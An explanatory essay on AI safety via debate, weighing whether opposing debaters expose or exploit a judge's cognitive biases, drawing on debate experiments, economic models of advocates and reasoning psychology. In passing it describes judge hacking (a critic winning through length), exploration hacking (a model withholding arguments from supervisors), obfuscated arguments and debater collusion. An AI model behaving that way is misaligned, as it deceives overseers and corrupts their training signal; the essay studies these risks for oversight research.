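# Whether adversarial debate exposes or exploits a judge's cognitive biases

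## What a debate judge does, and the two claims about bias

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which made the better case. The underlying problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is that a supervisor must tell good answers from bad ones even when they cannot work out the right answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that an opponent could make this possible by pointing out what the supervisor had missed. OpenAI's short public version, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the arrangement to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury and acknowledged that human judges might be too biased for it to work.

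### One debate, from question to verdict

In the 2018 version by Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater a correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that the experimenters can count how often the correct side wins.

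In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued over two possible answers to each question about a science-fiction short story. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. The judge first entered a probability for each answer, usually close to even. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. Each debater had 750 characters per turn for argument and rebuttal, of which 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they came from the text. On each of her turns, the judge could question the debaters. She then revised her probabilities and either asked for another round or ended the debate, with her last probabilities as the verdict.

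The scoring makes the incentives plain. The judge received

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who finished at 90% on the correct answer lost about 0.15 points, one who finished at 50% lost a full point, and one who finished at 10% lost more than three. Each debater received log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's own answer, true or false. A debater's score therefore depended on the truth only through the judge.

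If debaters alternate, the second can reply to the first within a round, but the first cannot reply back. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used them because earlier work had found that alternating turns could tilt the judge towards the second speaker. Each debater had three turns of about 100 words, and the researchers also swapped the order in which the arguments appeared.

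### Why the verdict matters

The proposal uses the judge's verdict as a reward in training, so whatever the winning debater did becomes more likely next time. A mistaken verdict can therefore affect more than the question being debated. The two debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, but by then the model has learned whatever habits won votes.

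Human verdicts are also expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected most debates to be judged by a second model trained to predict a human judge's decisions. A model trained on a judge's verdicts will tend to pick up the judge's leanings too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a way of producing reward labels. A weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and the paper tests whether the resulting label is better than one based on the answer alone.

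This is why a judge's biases matter more here than in an ordinary argument. In judge hacking, debaters learn through training to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a small instance from preliminary runs, in which the critic came to dominate the game by writing long answers, which the judge favoured.

### Consultancy and information asymmetry

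To find out whether an opponent helps, experimenters need a condition without one. They usually choose consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser argues for one of the two answers, assigned at random with equal probability, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate.

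They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to give answers that sound right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) write in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that when an adviser produces no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it.

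Consultancy is a harsh comparison, though, because a coin toss assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, add that the coin toss rules out a more ordinary danger, that a judge who knows the adviser is usually right stops checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer to defend.

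Many debate experiments, including those with the short stories above, also depend on information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters can read evidence the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters this advantage in knowledge because few AI systems in 2018 could reason better than a human judge. It is a convenient but inexact substitute for better reasoning, because a judge who has not read a story can still understand every sentence quoted from it, while a judge who knows little immunology may see all the evidence and still not understand it. Carro and colleagues used no hidden texts and relied on a difference in general ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating before lay people and less capable models.

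### Random and systematic error

Every judge makes mistakes, and when verdicts are used as a training signal, the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. A random error, such as a tired judge misreading a date, is as likely to hurt one side as the other, so these errors average out over many judgments. If three judges each err independently 30% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about 22% of the time, and larger panels are wrong even less often.

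A systematic error pushes verdicts in a predictable direction. For example, a judge may assume that the longer speech is better researched. Three judges who share this habit will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them corrects little. Debaters can also easily learn to exploit the habit by writing longer speeches, whereas they cannot learn to cause a random error.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats these errors as central to its work on human supervision. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda traces them to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the institute, formalises the difference between random and systematic errors by treating the human judge as a source of answers that a protocol may consult. Asking often enough recovers the truth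 if the answers are merely noisy, but if they are systematically wrong, the protocol has to find different questions to ask. A low overall error rate offers limited protection, because trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge. If people go wrong on only 2% of the questions they normally meet, debaters could steer towards that 2%.

Three families of systematic error come up repeatedly in research on persuasion and judgment:

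- Framing and order effects: the same facts produce different verdicts depending on how a speaker describes them and which the judge hears first, as in anchoring, the pull of an initial figure or account on everything that follows.
- Fluency and other surface heuristics: the judge takes smooth prose, length, credentials or technical vocabulary as a sign of truth, and such a feature is a peripheral cue when it persuades without the judge examining the argument.
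- Motivated reasoning: the judge tests unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones, and so tends to finish close to where she started.

### Exposure and exploitation

The optimistic claim comes from the 2018 paper, whose whole proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Applied to bias, this means that a debater who relies on a judge's error gives the opponent something to attack, and that the judge will correct the error once she hears the attack. Debate exposes a bias when an opponent's argument moves the judge away from an error she would otherwise have made.

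Exposure, as just defined, requires the judge's view to change. Kenton and colleagues read through logic problems that their strongest judge model had decided wrongly, and found that the losing debater had often identified the flaw but the judge had not used the point. Exposure failed in those cases, however good the rebuttal was.

Exploitation occurs when a debater gains votes through a feature of the presentation or the judge that has no bearing on which answer is true. The pessimistic claim is that skilled debaters win this way even against an opponent. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that a biased judge could end up giving unbiased verdicts if she is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias, but could end up more biased than before if she is happy to hear it confirmed. They suspected that debate improves a judge above some threshold of ability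 and makes her worse below it, but they called this an intuition.

The two claims need different tests. An experimenter can test for exposure by comparing verdicts with and without the opponent. Testing for exploitation requires keeping both debaters and the evidence the same and changing only how one side argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran the second kind of test on debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to include, for example, fallacies or needless jargon. Sometimes this was the side accusing the real culprit, and sometimes it was the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The wordier speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so those rewrites changed slightly more than the manner of arguing.

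Rewriting both the correct and the incorrect side makes the design informative. Technique is anything that raises a debater's chance of winning regardless of which side is correct. Truth advantage is how much more likely a debater is to win when assigned the correct answer, with skill held equal. A judge can favour true answers by a wide margin and also favour a technique, such as jargon, by a smaller one.

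### A disputed repair bill

Suppose a garage quotes £900 to repair a car's brakes and then charges £1,400 because the mechanic found a second worn part and replaced it. The garage had promised in the written quote to ask before doing extra work, but nobody asked. A neighbour agrees to decide whether the customer owes the full bill. The correct answer is that the customer owes only £900.

The garage's speaker first says that a new braking system would have cost £4,000. The neighbour has no idea what brakes cost, and the £1,400 bill now seems moderate to her. If she heard nothing else, she would uphold it. The customer's speaker exposes the £4,000 as an anchor, replying that nobody proposed a new system, that the garage's speaker mentioned the figure to make the bill look small, and that the quote required the garage to ask first. The neighbour reads the quote and changes her mind.

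But the customer's speaker goes on to talk for ten minutes about caliper tolerances and rotor run-out, which have no bearing on whether the garage asked permission. The neighbour cannot follow it, takes it for expertise, and loses her last doubts. The speaker has exploited the neighbour's bias, even though the customer is in the right.

In a second version of the case, the garage telephoned and the customer agreed to the extra £500, so the correct answer is the full bill. The remark about the £4,000 is still irrelevant, but the clause in the quote no longer helps the customer. The lecture on calipers is just as impressive. If it sways the neighbour more than the garage's record of the call does, she gets the case wrong, misled by the same speaker who freed her from the anchor.

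If the two speakers were AI systems in training, the reward in the first case would reflect only that the customer's side had won. It would not distinguish the lecture from the point about the quote, so training could reinforce both.

### Compared with what

The two claims are therefore compatible. Over many questions, the change in a judge's accuracy equals the share of verdicts that move from wrong to right minus the share that move from right to wrong. Suppose a judge decides 60 of 100 disputes correctly on her own. If debate corrects 25 of her 40 mistakes and reverses 10 of her correct verdicts, she finishes with 75. If it corrects 10 and reverses 25, she finishes with 45. Exposure and exploitation may both be at work in each case. The arithmetic alone does not identify the cause, since a correct verdict can also go wrong because the honest debater argued badly, but a single accuracy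 figure can hide many changes in both directions. Carro and colleagues were able to observe both kinds of change because roughly half their judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, by design.

The size of debate's net effect depends on what it is compared with. The debate looks valuable if the neighbour would otherwise have heard only the garage, because she would then have decided wrongly. It looks unnecessary if she would otherwise have read the bill and the quote alone, because she might have noticed the clause and decided correctly. Even if debate helps on balance with untrained debaters, it may not help once they are trained, because training favours whichever route to the judge's vote is easier to learn.

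The most demanding comparison is with an ideal judge. Irving and Askell describe one using the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, as a person who answers after having her biases pointed out, with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate could beat both an unaided judge and consultancy and still fall well short of this ideal, leaving errors for a trained debater to find. Experimenters approximate the ideal by using questions whose answers they already know. As Irving and Askell observe, though, debate is meant for questions without known answers, and nobody can check the verdict on those.

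## The argument that an opponent corrects a judge's bias

Whether lying really is harder than refuting a lie is, for Irving and colleagues, an empirical matter that may come out differently in different settings. The claim also bundles several assumptions, and a reader can accept some while rejecting others. Applied to bias, the argument has five premises:

1. Every misleading argument has a rebuttal.
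2. The opponent can find it.
3. The opponent gains by giving it.
4. The judge recognises the rebuttal as the better argument.
5. The exchange adds no larger error of its own.

If all five hold, a debater who exploits a bias will lose to one who points it out. Irving and colleagues then expect both debaters to be honest at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only their own. Both would look for the most convincing true thing to say.

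### Finding the rebuttal

The best support for the first premise comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge working alone can settle only problems in the much smaller class P.

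Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half by subtraction. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob can always point to a false one. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and so on. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

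Some misleading arguments, however, contain no faulty step. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation that involves chance. In a long-range weather forecast, for instance, Alice could make each day follow plausibly from the one before, but choose the random element every day to reach an outcome that would almost never occur. Bob could not point to a faulty day, but he could attack the forecast as a whole, either by showing that some quantity drifts when its fluctuations should cancel or by producing an equally plausible run that ends differently. Irving and colleagues doubt that the first kind of evidence always exists, and they note that a dishonest debater could use the second against a fair forecast. The premise is therefore safer for arguments that go wrong at an identifiable point, such as the garage's irrelevant £4,000, which a single sentence was enough to answer.

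Even when a rebuttal exists, the opponent may be unable to find it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe, and they treat obfuscated arguments as a central obstacle. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with the computing power available. An example might be a financial projection with ten thousand linked assumptions, where both debaters can tell that the total is absurd but neither has time to find the assumption responsible. In older versions of debate, a debater has to identify the flaw to win, so a dishonest opponent can avoid losing by making a complicated argument.

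Their reply is a newer design called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks a conclusion into smaller claims, and the other assigns each claim a probability instead of finding the flaw. The design aims to set the rewards so that obfuscation loses. It depends on stability, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer. Where stability fails, the procedure returns no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. The debaters also need to be roughly equal in ability, so Irving and colleagues would use the same model for both.

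The third premise looks the most secure, because the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided this would make matters worse because, without an independent test of honesty, the two could collude on false statements that sounded consistent.

Yet a model might still avoid trying certain successful strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a model might withhold a good counterargument because it would reveal too much to its supervisors, and a second copy of the model might withhold it too. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could test for exploration hacking without working out the model's motives. For example, they could stop training one debater, keep training the other against it, and see whether the first starts to lose. If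 it doesn't, it was probably already playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee of this kind.

### Recognising the rebuttal

The fourth premise requires less of the judge than it may seem, because she does not have to think of the rebuttal herself. Irving and colleagues compare her to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur could not have found the moves and cannot evaluate most of them, but can count the score at the end to see who won.

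An argument can't be judged by counting a score, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, which is known as belief bias. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate follows a single line of argument, so the rebuttal may rest on something that both debaters take for granted but the judge does not believe. If the neighbour judging the repair bill thinks that garages may always charge for safety work, whatever the quote says, reading her the quote will do little to change her mind.

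Thompson and Schumann (1987) found a related weakness in undergraduates who judged how likely a suspect was to be guilty. The students learned that the suspect shared a characteristic with the culprit, and how common that characteristic was. In one experiment they also read two fallacious arguments about what the figure meant. Suppose, for example, that 1% of people have the characteristic and that the crime took place in a city of 200,000. A prosecutor might say that an innocent person has only a 1% chance of matching, so the suspect is 99% certain to be guilty. A defence lawyer might answer that 2,000 people in the city match, so the match is worth almost nothing. Both arguments are wrong. If the culprit certainly has the characteristic, a match multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, whatever the odds were on the other evidence, so a 10% chance of guilt becomes about 92%. Most of the students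 missed the error in at least one of the arguments, and their judgments of guilt followed the faulty reasoning. The result does not refute the fourth premise, because the students were never given a sound rebuttal that they could have preferred. It does show that an opposing argument can leave a judge with a second fallacy instead of a correction.

Defenders of debate can reply that belief bias varies between people and situations, and that people often recognise a good argument they could not have produced. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who resisted the bias, and suggest choosing judges with these traits or training them. They also expect strong debaters to learn to influence the judge's belief bias directly, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm if it is not.

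The fifth premise concerns harm that the debate itself can do. If every new statement swings the judge to the side that has just spoken, the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Irving and colleagues reply that experimenters can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. They also want a debater to lose after one exposed falsehood, which would discourage debaters from making doubtful points. But they suspect that judges may find this rule unnatural. A judge who has seen a debater's weaker point exposed may still believe the same debater's more emotional one. Training debaters to win could also make their emotional appeals more skilful, and one of the worries that Irving and colleagues list is headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!"

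### Why the dispute about bias turns on the fourth premise

If an unbiased judge replaced the neighbour, the first two premises would be just as doubtful, because no judge can use a rebuttal that doesn't exist or that nobody can find. The other premises would be much easier to defend. A debater gains from correcting an error only if the judge rewards the correction, and an irrelevant lecture on brake calipers does harm only if it impresses the judge. If the judge prefers the lecture to the correction, the zero-sum reward that was meant to encourage rebuttals would encourage irrelevant lectures instead. People who disagree about whether debate can overcome bias therefore disagree mainly about the fourth premise, even when they frame the dispute in terms of incentives or persuasive AI.

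Recchia and colleagues similarly require truthful arguments to have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and they note that human cognitive biases make this uncertain. In Buhl and colleagues' proposal, a model imitating human judges would decide most debates, so they require limits on both the humans' systematic errors about the world and the model's systematic errors about the humans. Developers could check for the humans' errors by running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, but good results there might not carry over to other fields. In those fields, developers could look only for biases that have already been identified. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues confine their argument to technical questions about AI research, partly because they expect moral and emotional biases to matter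 less there, but they still regard good human judgment as one of the hardest things to secure.

### What economists have proved about rival advocates

Economists studied a version of the same argument long before AI researchers did. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold it but cannot forge it.

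A sophisticated buyer can learn a product's quality from a single seller who knows it, without competition between sellers. She assumes that a silent seller has something to hide, so a seller with good news discloses it. This makes silence look worse, so a seller with middling news discloses too, until only the seller of the worst product stays silent. An unsophisticated buyer takes silence at face value, and the bad news stays hidden. A second interested party will not necessarily help her, since two sellers of the same faulty product would both keep quiet.

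Competition protects an unsophisticated decision-maker when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a dispute over money, an award that is too high hurts the person paying and one that is too low hurts the person receiving, so whoever would lose from a mistaken award has a reason to produce the missing evidence. Milgrom and Roberts find that if both sides have access to that evidence, the decision-maker may need neither prior knowledge nor any insight into the parties' strategies.

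Debate satisfies the condition about opposed interests by design, but only partly satisfies the one about verifiable information. In the short-story debates run by Michael and colleagues, the software verified each quotation but not the conclusions that the debaters drew from it. A judge with cognitive biases also differs from Milgrom and Roberts's unsophisticated decision-maker, who fails to ask why somebody is silent but understands the evidence in front of her.

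*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) addresses bias more directly. It models a civil trial in which each side pays to produce statistical evidence and shows the jury a selection. The jury starts with biased beliefs and naively takes the selection for a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that criticism of juries for bias may be overstated. But a litigant who faces a deeply prejudiced jury might decide that evidence is not worth its cost, and then the result no longer applies. The model also assumes that the jury is "Bayesian", meaning that it revises its biased beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.

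Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that hearing both parties is strictly better than an arbitrator's own inquiry, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. Suppose the garage says that it telephoned for permission. A garage that had called would probably have a record, so if it produces none, the neighbour can reasonably rule against it. If she had searched the files herself and found nothing, she could not be sure that she had looked in the right place. But Shin assumes an impartial arbitrator, so his result does not cover a neighbour who favours garages.

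Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither procedure is always superior, because the parties have better information but the investigator is neutral. They assumed that the adversarial decision depends on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence on each side, while the neutral investigator averages a sample.

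Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who has a reason to look for evidence. If an organisation can reward an investigator only according to the decision that follows from her work, she has a reason to stop looking once she has found evidence for one side. Equally good evidence for the other side may return the decision to where it started and lose her the reward. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own cause prevails, do not have this problem, although each may conceal whatever hurts that cause. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, considered decision-makers whose preferences nobody can observe, and argued that the more discretion they have, the stronger the case for leaving the search to the interested parties. A debate judge also has a great deal of discretion, and her leanings are usually hidden.

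Adding an advocate does not always give the judge more information. When revealing verifiable information is costly, one party's disclosure can replace another's, and Kartik and colleagues show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that an additional source can then leave the listener worse off. Debaters with a word limit face this kind of cost because every fact they reveal takes up space.

These models support the claim that opposition can make up for a judge's ignorance, her failure to suspect the parties' motives and, in Froeb and Kobayashi's model, a biased starting point. However, they all assume that the judge never mistakes a fluent but irrelevant argument for evidence, which is the part of the fourth premise that critics of debate doubt most.

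### Judge quality as an empirical unknown

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued that only experiments on people could settle whether human judges are good enough. Because AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, they proposed using people as the judge and both debaters, and testing whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If experimenters recruited debaters at random, honesty might win merely because nobody had practised lying. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to train against one another and experimenters to select those who won most often, though a better lie might still go undiscovered.

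In one of their own informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the one who was lying. She had misunderstood the question. The honest expert could easily have corrected her but did not know about the mistake, because nothing the other expert said revealed it. The same difficulty could arise with any bias that a judge does not voice. In their next attempt, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

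Irving and Askell also suggested starting from biases that psychologists had already measured. In one well-known study, researchers sent employers about 5,000 CVs and found that otherwise identical CVs had different chances of a reply depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. In a debate version, two people would argue over whether to call an applicant back. An argument that relied on the name might strike the judge as plainly racist once a debater had to make it aloud. Researchers could score this experiment without knowing which applicant deserved the job, since the answer should not depend on the name.

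They took some encouragement from research on forecasting, in which some amateurs consistently outperformed professionals and brief training improved people's predictions for a year or more. There might also be "superjudges", whom researchers could find or train. But nobody knew whether skill in judging debates on one subject would carry over to another. They also suspected that judges needed to reach some threshold of ability, which might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

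### A small model of a biased judge

A small model makes it easier to see how bias and technique combine. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let the chance of a correct verdict be

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* + *d*)),

where *a* is the truth advantage, *b* is the judge's standing bias (negative when it favours the false answer) and *d* is the correct side's technique minus the false side's. This is the logistic function, which turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 50%.

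| Situation | *a* | *b* | *d* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, equal technique | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| Standing bias towards the false answer | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| The same bias, plus a technique open only to the false side | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 43% |
| No bias, with the technique falling to either side equally often | 1.0 | 0 | +0.8 or −0.8 | 70% |

In this model, a rebuttal that exposes the judge's bias moves *b* from −0.5 back towards zero, which raises accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. A technique that only the false side can use lowers accuracy by about 20 points, to below 50%. Debate could therefore remove the original bias completely and still make the judge less accurate overall, if it also gave the false side a technique of its own with a large enough effect.

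The last row is the average of two cases. The correct side wins 86% of the time when it has the advantage in technique and 55% when the false side does. The average is 70%, only three points below the figure with equal technique. If both debaters used the technique in every debate, *d* would be zero and accuracy would stay at 73%.

The difference between the two kinds of technique grows when a question is decided by the majority verdict of several independent debates. If chance determines which side the technique helps in each debate, combining eleven verdicts raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to about 93%. If the technique always helps the false side, combining them lowers accuracy from 43% to about 31%. Irving and Askell make the same point through Condorcet's jury theorem, by which majority voting improves judgment that is slightly better than chance and worsens judgment that is slightly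 worse. Buhl and colleagues likewise worry only about a judge's systematic errors.

Technique therefore acts much like noise when both sides can use it, and like bias when it favours falsehood. A judge who is impressed by jargon may be less dangerous than she looks if honest debaters can use jargon just as well. She is more dangerous if she is impressed by something they cannot offer, such as a simple story about complicated events. If a particular question always gives the same side the edge in technique, for example because the false answer makes the better story, repeating the debate will not average that edge away. A very large edge also reduces accuracy when both sides are equally likely to have it. Raising the edge from 0.8 to 3.0 in the model lowers accuracy to 55%, although accuracy can never drop below one half as long as truth has some advantage and the judge has no standing bias.

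An experiment by Irving and colleagues contains an instance of errors becoming systematic. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Part of that gain came from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the judge could choose any digit, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

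Debate reduced errors and changed their pattern. With random pixels, the mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In debate, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, with the dishonest program passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that allowed the programs to reveal only pixels containing ink. The rule prevented the honest program from disproving an 8 by showing a blank space where one of its strokes should have been.

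## The argumentative theory of reasoning and its case for debate

Psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence that people reason badly, which looks discouraging for debate because it relies on a judge to recognise the better argument. Mercier and Sperber offer a more hopeful interpretation of this evidence in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), which they developed in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that people seem incompetent because experimenters usually test them alone, on abstract problems, whereas reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people. If they are right, a person may judge an argument well even if she could not have solved the problem herself.

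### Why people would evolve to argue

The theory starts from the problem that listening is worthwhile only if speakers are usually reliable, yet speakers can often gain by misleading. A deer's antlers are reliable evidence of its strength because a weak deer lacks the resources to grow them, but what people tell one another rarely comes with such proof. Listeners therefore need ways to filter what they hear, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They can adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, as children begin to do at about age three, and check whether a new claim fits what they already believe.

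Vigilance makes it hard for an honest speaker to convince a listener of something surprising. If he will not take her word for it, she can give him an argument, showing him that premises he already accepts support her conclusion. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate such arguments.

Producing reasons and evaluating them call for different standards. A speaker trying to persuade has little use for objections to her own view, and can open with a weak reason because a dissatisfied listener will tell her what is wrong with it. The listener has to be more careful because he risks being misled. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018) about the book, Mercier and Sperber described people's production of reasons as "biased and lazy" and their evaluation of others' reasons as "much more objective and demanding". On this view, confirmation bias, the tendency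 to look for support for what one already believes, is normal behaviour for an advocate.

Mercier and Sperber were writing about people, but their theory suggests a good division of labour for debate. The debaters produce the one-sided arguments, and the judge, who has no case of her own to defend, evaluates them. A debater who ignores the objections to his own side does little harm, because his opponent is looking for them. In consultancy, the judge would have to think of those objections herself.

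However, Mercier and Sperber hold that people judge by intuition whether a premise supports a conclusion. The theory therefore gives the judge no separate, unbiased faculty for inspecting arguments, and a sound rebuttal still has to seem sound to the judge. They also predict that people drift towards decisions that are easy to justify, even when other decisions would be better. A judge might therefore prefer a false answer that is easy to defend to a true one that is hard to explain.

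### Groups and the selection task

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle with four cards that show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back.

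In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil found that 9% of students working alone solved the problem, compared with 75% of small groups that discussed it. Later experiments with the same task found smaller improvements, such as from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. Psychologists use the term "truth wins" for the usual pattern, in which one member who understands the problem can convince the rest.

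Persuasion by a member who already has the right answer cannot fully explain the groups' success. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 38% of groups of five would contain a solver. Many of the successful groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. Mercier and Sperber explain that several members can each be partly right, and the group keeps the correct parts through discussion. This supports deliberation, but much of the benefit does not carry over to a judge who only listens.

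Oaksford and colleagues suggested in 1999 that groups might instead succeed because they defer to their cleverest member or because people try harder in company. Mercier and Sperber reply that, in transcripts, most participants give up their first answer only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong. General intelligence also correlates only modestly with success on the task (0.33), so deferring to the cleverest member would often fail. As for effort, groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve, and paying people for correct answers does little to improve their reasoning.

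### Argument or confidence

A more serious rival explanation is that groups follow whoever sounds most confident. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave easy mathematical problems to pairs of people. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. In a debate, either side could use confidence to sway the judge.

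Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tried to separate the influence of an argument from that of the speaker's confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, though most people first think of 10 cents. After answering, each student read a printed argument from another participant, without being told who had given it or how confident that person had been. Students who had started with the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Nobody switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 35 opportunities.

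A second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it cannot be determined. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one. Those who had been most confident were no less likely to change.

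In a follow-up that comes closer to a debate, participants read an argument for each side. Of the 50 who started with a wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one, and all five who started with the right answer kept it. Accuracy in this group rose from 9% to 47%, a large improvement, but more than half the participants still finished with a wrong answer after reading a short, complete proof of the right one.

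Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the good argument persuaded people because of its wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which cannot be determined, and showed new participants the same two arguments. The formerly good argument was now invalid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people who had answered correctly (4%), compared with 42% of readers when it was sound. This is direct evidence of a truth advantage, and because the wording stayed the same, the test resembles those that debate researchers run for exploitation. But the argument came from an ordinary participant who believed it, and a debater trained to make the invalid version persuasive would presumably have written something else.

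Confidence had more room to operate in the third experiment, in which Swiss students solved the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share giving the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups that contained a solver, the solver's answer prevailed, although in four of them somebody else had been the most confident. (Trouche and colleagues left out one further group, whose members had overruled a solver on the ground that a widower, for example, might be neither "married" nor "not married".)

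Results were more mixed among ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 discussions that included a child who had solved the problem. In the third problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but €10 is the tempting answer. The solvers prevailed in only 8 of 13 groups, and confident children with the wrong answer often won. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the solvers could do the sum but could not explain what was wrong with the other answer.

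An expert debater might do better. In earlier research, the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12% when the problem involved two different objects instead of one object bought twice. An honest debater who knew this could ask the judge to imagine two different stamps. The case for debate is stronger if more skilled debaters know better how to correct a specific misunderstanding, as well as how to sound sure.

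### Rejecting one's own argument

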